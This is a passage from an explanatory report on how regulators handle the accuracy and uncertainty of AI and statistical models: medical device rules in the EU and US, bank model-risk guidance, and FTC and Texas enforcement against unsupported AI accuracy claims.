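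The parallel regulation for laboratory tests is more specific. It lists analytical measures, such as the smallest amount of a substance that the test can detect, and clinical ones, such as sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive results that are correct. Companies selling software that analyses blood results can work from this list, but those selling software that reads X-rays must work out which performance characteristics matter. Outsiders may have trouble comparing X-ray products, because companies must publish a summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, and most diagnostic software is in neither group.

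Much of this software will also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from August 2028. In June 2025 the EU's device coordination group and its AI board published *MDCG 2025-6* (European Commission, 2025), which gives joint answers on how the Act and device law fit together. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a high-risk classification under the Act does not move a device into a higher medical risk class. The term "deployer" in the Act also differs in meaning from "user" in device law. For software that reads scans, the hospital would normally be the deployer and the radiologist the user, so a manufacturer has to write for both a purchaser and a clinician.

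The manufacturer can use largely the same evidence for both laws. The AI Act makes manufacturers set metrics and thresholds in advance, and OpenRegulatory's guide *MDCG 2025-6* advises them to connect these to validation, the instructions and the triggers for action after sale. For instance, the minimum sensitivity set for a tumour program should also determine when a later fall in performance requires a correction. The guide also advises assessing each change to the model separately under each law.

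The division between the two laws could still change. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission the power to limit overlapping requirements, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices out of the part of the Act whose requirements apply to products directly.

### Devices that write or converse

A test of an AI that screens for diabetic retinopathy has one question to answer per patient, which is whether the patient has the disease. A generative product that drafts radiology reports may mention a lung nodule, a broken rib, a misplaced tube and an enlarged heart in the same paragraph. Reuter's *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (2026) describes a planned feature that would write preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings.

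The IDx-DR trial included 198 patients with the disease, and its confidence interval for sensitivity was about nine percentage points wide. To get a similar interval for a finding present in one X-ray out of 500, a company would need about 100,000 X-rays from routine practice. It could instead assemble a smaller test set with a higher proportion of rare findings, but the share of the AI's alarms that were correct would then no longer match hospital practice. Neither test would detect every kind of mistake in a written report, such as a reference to an earlier scan that never took place.

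At its first meeting, in November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed how to oversee such devices through their whole life cycle, according to MedTech Dive. Its second meeting, in November 2025, covered generative products for mental health. The agency described a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and asked what would change if a company sold it without a prescription or for other patients. Either extension would change the population in which the company had to show benefit and look for harm. A right answer is also harder to define for a conversation than for a photograph of a retina.

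In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. According to a consultancy's summary, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper would grade risk on one scale for how independently the software acts, from only giving information to acting without supervision, and on another for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

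The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evidence before sale, which it says is inspired by how human clinicians are examined and credentialed. The law firm Katten describes two parts, benchmarking outside the clinic and then clinical confirmation. MedTech Dive explains that the reason for the change is that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test. After sale, a company might repeat the benchmarks and check the results against the thresholds it met before sale. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

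An exam score is weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a doctor. A medical exam samples a small part of what a doctor must know, but examiners can assume that a candidate who answers the hard questions will manage the easy ones, and the candidate has also spent years under supervision. A language model can fail where a person with the same score would not. Clinical confirmation is therefore the more valuable part of the proposal, but it raises the problem of sample sizes again.

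Disclosure is more complicated when a device maker builds on another company's model. One idea in the paper is that the model company could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information in a "master file". The regulator could then know more about the model than the device maker does, and the hospital would still see only what the device maker published.

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the safety and performance of these products to be the responsibility of technology companies, which they consider best equipped to evaluate them. A hospital could not repeat a trial of 100 findings, but only the hospital sees how the product performs on its own patients. Manufacturers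 will therefore need its records for any monitoring that replaces evidence gathered before sale.

### What the FDA has let through

Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device depends on what counts as one. After the discussion paper came out, when the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that none was generative. But in June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

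UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software returns a dose instruction under a plan set by a clinician. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the December 2025 clearance names a "Conversation Service" but no language model, and marks both non-clinical performance and clinical studies "Not applicable". The company did supply usability studies and software tests, and later changes must preserve the deterministic dosing logic, which always gives the same dose for the same inputs.

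Innolitics concludes in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that a conversational layer probably collects the facts and passes them to a fixed calculator, but cautions that the announcement might concern a newer clearance. If its reading is right, both statements about UpDoc can be defended, because the part that determines treatment is not generative. The remaining risk is that the conversational layer gets a fact wrong. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the software records 150, the calculator will base the dose on the wrong blood sugar. The public summary contains no rate for such errors, although a company could test this narrow task with a few thousand recorded conversations.

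Other products have taken different routes:

| Product | What it does | Position with the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | Collects patient reports by voice or text and gives insulin instructions | Cleared December 2025 |
| Chest XRay | Detects and locates specified chest abnormalities, using software derived from a broad "foundation" model | Cleared September 2026 |
| Cognita CXR | Drafts reports from chest X-rays | Breakthrough designation, March 2026 |
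| Aidoc's report feature | Drafts reports covering more than 100 findings | Breakthrough designation, June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai's report software | Drafts radiology reports | Breakthrough designation, November 2026 |
| Limbic's Unpacked | Provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent | On sale in a pilot, without authorisation |

A breakthrough designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but does not permit it to sell the product. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that Cognita improved reading efficiency, a measure of speed, by 18% in preliminary data. The cleared Chest XRay software described in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) shows that a company can still make an accuracy claim for software built on a general model.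 If the company restricts the output to named abnormalities, it can count correct detections and false alarms in the usual way.

The pilot, known as TEMPO, lets participating companies sell products without prior authorisation while they collect real-world data. Innolitics expects companies to use those data in a later application for authorisation. Early patients therefore use a product before its maker has the performance evidence that a label would normally summarise.

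### Decision support and the health-records rule

Some medical software does not go through this review because in 2016 Congress excluded certain decision support from the legal definition of a device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the statute requires that the software not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments, that it work with medical information and support a health professional's decision, and that the professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently. A tool that suggests antibiotics to a doctor and shows the relevant guideline could qualify for the exclusion, but not if it gave the same advice directly to patients.

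The FDA loosened its interpretation in final guidance in January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA took no public comments beforehand and that the guidance does not specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a boost for AI innovation.

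To stay outside device law, developers must let doctors check their software's reasoning. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the FDA expects clear, accessible documentation. Doctors can check a calculator's published formula, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. With a language model, doctors can therefore check only the sources and patient data that the system displays.

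A separate rule fills part of the gap for software inside electronic health records. The US health department's office for health IT, then called the ONC (2024), issued it in January 2024 to cover "decision support interventions" in certified record systems. Developers must give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer cautions against, its training data, and measures of validity and fairness. A developer must say whether anyone has tested the tool on data from outside the original source, but may state that results from such tests are not available.

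A tool can perform worse on outside data than its developer reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis alert from the records company Epic at a Michigan hospital system. The tool flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which is a sensitivity of 33%. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, while its developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Under the later rule, a hospital could at least see whether a high figure came only from the developer's own data.

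The rule applied widely because certified health IT supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. The duty applies to predictive tools supplied as part of certified health IT, according to the law firm Covington (2026), so it did not cover every tool that hospitals use.

In December 2025 the same office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed removing these requirements, which it calls the AI "model card". It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and the government's policy of reducing AI regulation. The first reason has some merit, because busy clinicians may not read a list of 31 items. But a hospital committee choosing between two sepsis tools has more time to read the figures and more use for them.

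Comments on the proposal to end the model card requirements closed in February 2026, and ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* still described it as a proposal in August. If the office adopts it as drafted, the requirements will end on the day the final rule is published, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A hospital that wanted to know how a supplier's sepsis alert had performed elsewhere would then have to ask for the results before signing the contract.

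## Model uncertainty in bank supervision

A bank that scores loan applications with a model is responsible for the results, whether it built the model or bought it. American bank supervisors therefore ask the bank to account for the model's errors to its managers and directors and to government examiners, but not to applicants.

This arrangement suits one kind of error. If a model underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank loses money, and a large enough loss can bring the bank down. If a model marks a reliable applicant as risky, the bank loses some interest and the applicant may lose a house. Supervisors concerned with the safety of banks have less reason to look for wrongly refused applicants, and the bank, like an employer with a CV sorter, rarely discovers them. (The EU AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so its duty to declare accuracy will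 apply there too.)

### What supervisors expected from 2011

From April 2011 to April 2026, the standard American text on model risk was SR 11-7, named after the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would move together under stress.

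The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs may be partly expert judgement, but the output must be quantitative. A formula that estimates the chance of default from income and debts is clearly a model. A program that drafts customer letters is hard to fit into this definition, even if it runs on a language model that calculates probabilities for every word.

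The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), also states that all models have "some degree of uncertainty and inaccuracy" because they are imperfect representations of reality. A bank should be able to show that it understands this and allows for it, but the agencies left the method to the bank. It could put a confidence interval around an estimate or report a range instead of a single figure. Where it could not quantify the uncertainty, it could make the estimate more cautious, give it less weight, or use it only alongside another method.

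However, the agencies were wary of relying on conservative estimates alone to deal with model uncertainty. An extreme value from a model's range of possible losses is not conservative if the model got the range wrong, and managers who know that every figure is padded will start to discount the figures.

To find out how wrong a model might be, the bank had to validate it in three ways. Reviewers examined its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data made sense for the purpose. A mortgage model built entirely on years of rising house prices might fail this review. Staff then monitored the model in use, for example by comparing it with other models and recording each time an employee overrode it. If the overrides regularly improved the results, the model probably needed revision. The third check, outcomes analysis, compared the model's outputs with what later happened.

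All this depended on what the agencies called "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They need the right incentives and enough technical competence and influence in the bank. The agencies did not think the staff who use a model could do this alone, because they are less likely to question an error that benefits them. For example, a lending team with a bonus for volume is more likely to complain about a model that refuses too many applicants than about one that approves too many.

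Banks were to review each model at least once a year, and senior managers were to report significant model risk to the board. If a bank lacked the data to validate a model, it was to record the gap, tell the people relying on the results, and compensate with other controls.

### Back-testing a default model

Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that tests a model on a period whose data the developers did not use to build it. Suppose a bank sorts 7,600 borrowers into three grades on 1 January, and its model forecasts the share of each grade that will default within a year. On 31 December the bank counts the defaults in each grade and compares them with the forecast.

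| Grade | Borrowers | Forecast default rate | Forecast defaults | Range consistent with the forecast | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0.5% | 25 | 15 to 35 | 31 |
| B | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 28 to 52 | 58 |
| C | 600 | 10% | 60 | 46 to 74 | 71 |
| All | 7,600 | 1.6% | 125 | 104 to 146 | 160 |

The range shows how far chance alone would usually move the count if the forecast were right. With n borrowers and a forecast default rate of p, the formula is:

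range = n × p ± 1.96 × √(n × p × (1 − p))

For grade B that gives a range of 40 ± 12.3. The 58 actual defaults are well outside it, so the forecast for grade B was probably too low. Grades A and C pass when the bank tests them separately, but their defaults also exceeded the forecast, and the total of 160 is too far outside its range for chance to explain easily. A bank that only tested each grade separately could conclude that just the grade B forecast was wrong when the whole model was too optimistic.

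The model still ranks the borrowers correctly, since 0.6% of grade A defaulted, 2.9% of grade B and 11.8% of grade C. Under the 2011 guidance, ranking and forecast accuracy are separate qualities that need separate tests. A bank mostly needs the ranking if it uses the model only to decide whom to refuse, but it needs accurate forecasts to decide how much money to set aside. If each default costs $10,000, this bank prepared for losses of $1.25 million and lost $1.6 million.

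The bank then has to find the cause, which could be a factor missing from the model, another design mistake, or chance. The formula assumes that borrowers default independently, but in a recession they do not, so the realistic range is wider than the table shows. The bank could therefore argue that 160 defaults were just a bad year, since its data on 7,600 borrowers include only one observation of the economy. But if unemployment rose that year and the model has no input for unemployment, the bank has found a missing factor and should rebuild or recalibrate the model. Until then, it could multiply its forecasts by 1.28, the ratio of actual to forecast defaults.

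### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it to national banks in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, many had considered the old text too prescriptive but unclear in key areas.

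| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | Only a complex one, so simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory are out |
| Uncertainty | All models have some, and banks should show that they allow for it | Models can have limitations, which users benefit from understanding |
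| Ways to allow for it | Confidence intervals, ranges, cautious adjustments, other models | Adjustments and complementary analysis, with no mention of confidence intervals |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

The new text keeps much of the old method. Banks should still compare outputs with outcomes, monitor models in use, and have experts with enough independence and standing to challenge them. The Federal Reserve also acknowledges that material risk can remain after rigorous validation. A bank that ran the back-test above would be following both the old text and the new one.

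Banks are no longer expected to give their managers a range such as "104 to 146" rather than a single figure such as "125". The 2011 text treated uncertainty as a property of every model, so a bank with none to report had evidently not looked for it. The new text refers to limitations and errors, and a reviewer can plausibly report having found none. The word "uncertainty" remains in a warning about using a model beyond its intended purpose.

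The agencies now also state that non-compliance with the guidance will not result in "supervisory criticism", the formal comments with which examiners tell a bank to fix something. In a footnote, they reserve the power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its model for predicting loan defaults would now have to argue that this was unsafe, whereas before the examiner could have criticized the missing validation itself.

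Supervisors may still get much of what they ask for. According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the agencies had called it guidance. Banks had treated it as a standard for 15 years, and the largest are unlikely to dismantle their validation teams because of a footnote. But a bank under pressure to cut costs now has a good argument for doing less. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue supervisory criticism, because those policies could obstruct oversight of risks that AI increases.

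### Why the agencies left out generative AI

The agencies exclude generative AI and AI agents because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A machine-learning model that forecasts defaults is still in scope. The bank's general risk management should determine the controls for excluded tools.

The guidance may cover only part of a product. Suppose a language model extracts income from applicants' payslips, and a model that predicts loan defaults then uses that figure. The guidance covers the default model but not the language model. If the language model misreads 2% of the payslips, the guidance covers those errors only as poor input data for the default model.

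There are good reasons for leaving generative AI out. American Banker argues that SR 11-7 was designed for deterministic statistical models, and that applying it rigidly to language models made compliance uncertain and slowed careful projects as well as reckless ones. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. The strongest technical reason concerns back-testing. A default forecast can be checked within a year, but no later event shows whether a summary of a customer's complaint was right. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, and its supplier may replace it before the bank has finished testing.

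The same column objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Banks must still operate safely and soundly, so examiners can still ask how a bank tests its generative tools. The bank now has to guess what answer will satisfy them. Agents make this worse because one agent's output becomes another's input. If five agents handle a loan file in turn, each makes a mistake in 2% of files, and none corrects the others, about 10% of files will end up with a mistake. Testing each agent separately would not reveal how often the whole process fails. Another column, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also argues that banks must still deal with these risks. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

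Novelty is a weak reason for excluding these tools altogether. The 2011 guidance already covered models that a bank could not yet validate, advising banks to record the gap, warn users and limit the model's use. Even the 2026 text gives much the same advice for when a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete. Banks can state a model's purpose clearly, subject it to independent challenge and monitor it even if it doesn't produce a number. They can also adapt outcomes analysis. If a language model sorts complaints by subject, staff can re-read 500 of them each month and count the mistakes, checking the model against their own judgement instead of a later event. The agencies could have excluded the statistical tests that don't fit and kept the rest.

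The agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information, a formal call for comments, on model risk and banks' use of generative and agentic AI. There was no clear sign of it by early December 2026. In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that regulators had already begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) described regulators stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

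State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Most state-supervised banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the state material may matter more to them than the federal guidance.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

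On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, with a framework for its own examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, taken from a recent executive order. The OCC uses it for everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, including a bank's customer service chatbot. The framework is mainly relevant to generative AI and agents, because the April guidance applies to other kinds of AI.

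The OCC suggests classifying a tool by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. The April guidance, by contrast, associates complexity with higher risk and excludes fixed rules with no theory behind them. The payment agent could fall outside the April guidance on both counts, but it is central to the November framework.

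The OCC considers that some established model risk principles may be instructive for generative systems. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adapt how often, how widely and how independently it checks a system, depending on factors such as the consequences of failure, how fast the system changes, whether its answers vary, and how far the bank depends on an outside supplier that keeps updating the system. How rigorously the bank tests the system may also depend on how material its use is.

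The most useful advice is about monitoring. Metrics and thresholds can reflect how much variation the bank expects, and monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Suppose a chatbot answers 200,000 questions a month and gets 99% of them right, but gives ten customers in arrears the wrong deadline for avoiding repossession. If staff check 1,000 answers at random, there is a 95% chance that they will miss all ten errors, and the monthly report will show about 99% accuracy. To find these errors, the bank would have to search for answers about repossession and check them all.

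The OCC's framework does not bind banks, and the OCC did not write it as a set of expectations. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not use it to assess themselves. They also do not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. But Morrison Foerster notes that the framework shows what examiners may consider, and a compliance officer preparing for an inspection will read it. It could become a standard in practice, as SR 11-7 did, though its cautious wording gives a bank more room to disagree with an examiner.

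This may be close to what some critics of new rules wanted. In September, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools they could use on these systems.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

Other supervisors mostly apply their general approach to generative AI. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model resembles the 2011 American one but allows qualitative output, so it fairly easily covers a language model that writes an assessment of a borrower. The statement also describes "post-model adjustments", which are changes to a model's output where the model does not adequately reflect a risk or uncertainty. Banks should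 apply these through a consistent process and have them independently reviewed. The lender in the back-test would have to justify its 28% increase as such an adjustment.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods and refers to "results" rather than quantitative estimates. It calls for more intensive checks on riskier models. The American agencies justify their new flexibility by the same principle, but the Canadian guideline makes no exception for generative AI.

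In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed separate guidelines for AI. They would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls throughout the AI's life cycle. They would have a year to adapt once the guidelines are final.

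From May 2027, an international bank that uses the same language model to assess loan files in Toronto and New York will be expected to validate it as a model in Canada, while American guidance on model risk excludes it. Testing it once, to the Canadian standard, will probably be cheaper than defending two different sets of validation documents for the same model.

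## Evidence for accuracy claims in consumer protection law

Bank examiners can ask about a model even if the bank has never made claims about it, while consumer protection agencies usually start from an advertisement. An American company may generally sell an AI product without disclosing its accuracy, but if it advertises the product as "98% accurate", it must already have evidence for that figure.

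### The American rule

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive acts and practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it matters to their decision to buy or use the product. The FTC counts claims about a product's performance as material.

A seller can break this law by making a false claim or by making a claim without a reasonable basis for it at the time. The FTC explains the second rule in a policy statement appended to a 1984 decision. Anyone who makes an objective claim implies that there are grounds for it, and consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller was guessing. A company that advertises 90% accuracy without testing therefore breaks the law when the advertisement appears, even if a test run after the FTC's first letter shows 92%. The FTC may consider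 the late test when deciding whether to bring a case or how strict an order to seek, but the company cannot use it in place of the evidence it should have had.

The amount of evidence a seller needs depends first on the advertisement. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests that the phrase suggests. If the advertisement indicates no particular level of support, the FTC weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable.

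Suppose one app identifies garden birds from photographs, another identifies edible mushrooms, and both sellers advertise 95% accuracy. The mushroom seller needs much better evidence, because the app's mistakes can kill someone. A few hundred photographs of common species might be enough to support the bird app's claim, but experts would want to see how the mushroom app handles the deadly species, which a random sample of photographs might hardly contain.

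The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025) defines "competent and reliable evidence" as tests, research or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated it objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must be scientific where professionals would expect that. This definition works well for headache pills, because doctors broadly agree on how to run a drug trial. For AI products, there is often no generally accepted method for producing such evidence. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards for AI performance claims are still being developed.

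The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. The companies in the four FTC cases below settled, so no court decided whether their evidence was good enough.

### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a detector of AI-written text, mainly to marketers. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts written by people or by ChatGPT, and put it online with their test results. Workado took the 98.3% figure from their results on academic text.

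The same students had published results on other kinds of text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic content was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC's press release misleadingly gave the second figure, which is the model's sensitivity, as the detector's accuracy rate. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of each kind, then in every 1,000 texts the model would have caught 266 of the 500 AI-written ones and cleared 479 of the 500 human ones (266 + 479 = 745 correct). It would rarely have accused a human writer, but about a third of the texts it cleared would have been AI-written. A marketer checking whether a text would pass as human could therefore not rely much on an all-clear, though a student afraid of a false accusation would have had less to complain about.

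To support the claim, Workado would have needed a test on the marketing copy and blog posts its customers submit, with samples written by each chatbot it named. The students' work could have supported at most a claim of "98% on research abstracts, tested with ChatGPT".

The order bars unsupported claims and requires Workado to keep records of its testing. The list of required records is a decent guide to testing a classifier. It covers why Workado chose its methods and metrics, the mix of cases in the test data, the steps it took to keep training data out of the test, and why the test data suit the expected use. Workado must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, including complaints.

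Customers see little of this. The FTC's notice to the public, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), describes a further duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The order's definitions refer to a provision on such a statement, but the order does not contain that provision. Workado had to email its subscribers that the FTC found its proof lacking, but the email did not have to include the 74.5% or 53.2% figures.

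### Facial recognition and weapons scanners

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for products such as home security systems. It claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on millions of faces, and could not be fooled by a photo or video. The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* compared these claims with the results of public tests by NIST, to which the company had submitted its algorithms. Their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, they were not among the best 100 algorithms when ranked by how often they failed to match two pictures of the same person. The company had trained its software on pictures of about 100,000 people and variants it generated from those pictures.

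IntelliVision's rank depended on the test. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the company came 74th and 95th in two other NIST tests. It could safely have claimed to be "74th in NIST's test" if it had named the test and the date. To support "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market", it needed to rank near the top in whatever test a buyer would have in mind.

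"Zero bias" is harder to support, because people disagree about what it means and no test can show that a difference is exactly zero. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, declined to accept that unbiased software must have equal error rates for every group, and listed other possible definitions (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). But because IntelliVision had not specified a definition, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of its claim, including equal error rates. The company could have said which error rates it compared, between which groups, and how large a difference its test could have detected.

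An FTC order bars IntelliVision from claiming a lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024). The FTC finalised the order in January 2025.

Evolv sold AI-powered scanners to stadiums, hospitals and more than 800 schools. According to the FTC, it claimed they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, be faster and more accurate than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. In October 2022 a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After the school raised the sensitivity setting, the false alarm rate was 50%, but the FTC did not specify in its summary whether that meant half of alarms or half of screenings.

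No evidence could have supported a claim to detect "all weapons", but a 2021 field test at a stadium could have supported a more modest one. NBC Chicago reported that the scanners caught most guns in that test but only 58% of knives. The company released a 25-page report on the test and withheld a 52-page one, which became public by mistake. An honest brochure would have given the catch rate for each type of weapon and the false alarm rate at the same setting. A seller who quotes the catch rate from a sensitive setting and the false alarm rate from a lenient one is describing performance that the scanner doesn't achieve at any single setting.

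The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), closes that gap. It requires evidence for claims about detecting weapons, about ignoring harmless items, and separately about doing both together. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order did not give this right to schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because they had been able to see how well the scanners worked.

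### A robot lawyer and a hallucination rate

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer" without giving an accuracy figure. It said the service could draft "ironclad" letters and sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website attributed praise to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young contributors. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the company had never tested whether the service performed like a lawyer, and had no lawyers check the quality of its documents. An assault victim who wanted to sue got a half-page letter based on a short phrase describing the incident.

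The FTC treated DoNotPay's phrase "robot lawyer" as a claim that the service does a lawyer's work to a lawyer's standard. To support it, DoNotPay could have given the same 200 client problems to its software and to practising lawyers, then had other lawyers grade the results without knowing which were which. It would have needed to do this for each type of work, because drafting a good parking appeal doesn't show that the software can handle a divorce settlement, and the company claimed to cover 200 areas of law. The FTC's final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming to perform like a professional in any field without competent and reliable evidence.

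States have consumer protection laws of their own. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' charts for hospital staff. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same figure. The attorney general found the metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces paid nothing, denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that its rate was accurate.

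Readers of the advertisement could not have checked the rate, because "one in 100,000" was given without a unit. If Pieces counted sentences and a summary has 20 of them, a hospital could expect one severe error in 5,000 summaries. If it counted summaries, the error rate would be 20 times lower. To support the claim, Pieces would have had to define "severe", have clinicians compare a very large number of summaries with the full charts, and report how often two clinicians disagreed about an error.

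The settlement addresses this weakness. According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), the company must define each metric in its marketing and disclose how it calculated it. The company can instead hire an independent auditor, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). It must also tell customers about the product's training data, limits and possible misuse. These duties last five years. Hospitals got more useful information from this agreement than Workado's customers got from theirs.

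### Enforcement since then

The FTC's accuracy cases continued after the change of administration in 2025, and its order against Workado became final that August, under Ferguson. In a 2024 statement on DoNotPay, Ferguson had written that businesses exploiting hype about AI to cheat people "should expect a knock on the door". The agency has retreated elsewhere, setting aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Rytr's writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, and the case concerned what users might do with the tool rather than its accuracy.

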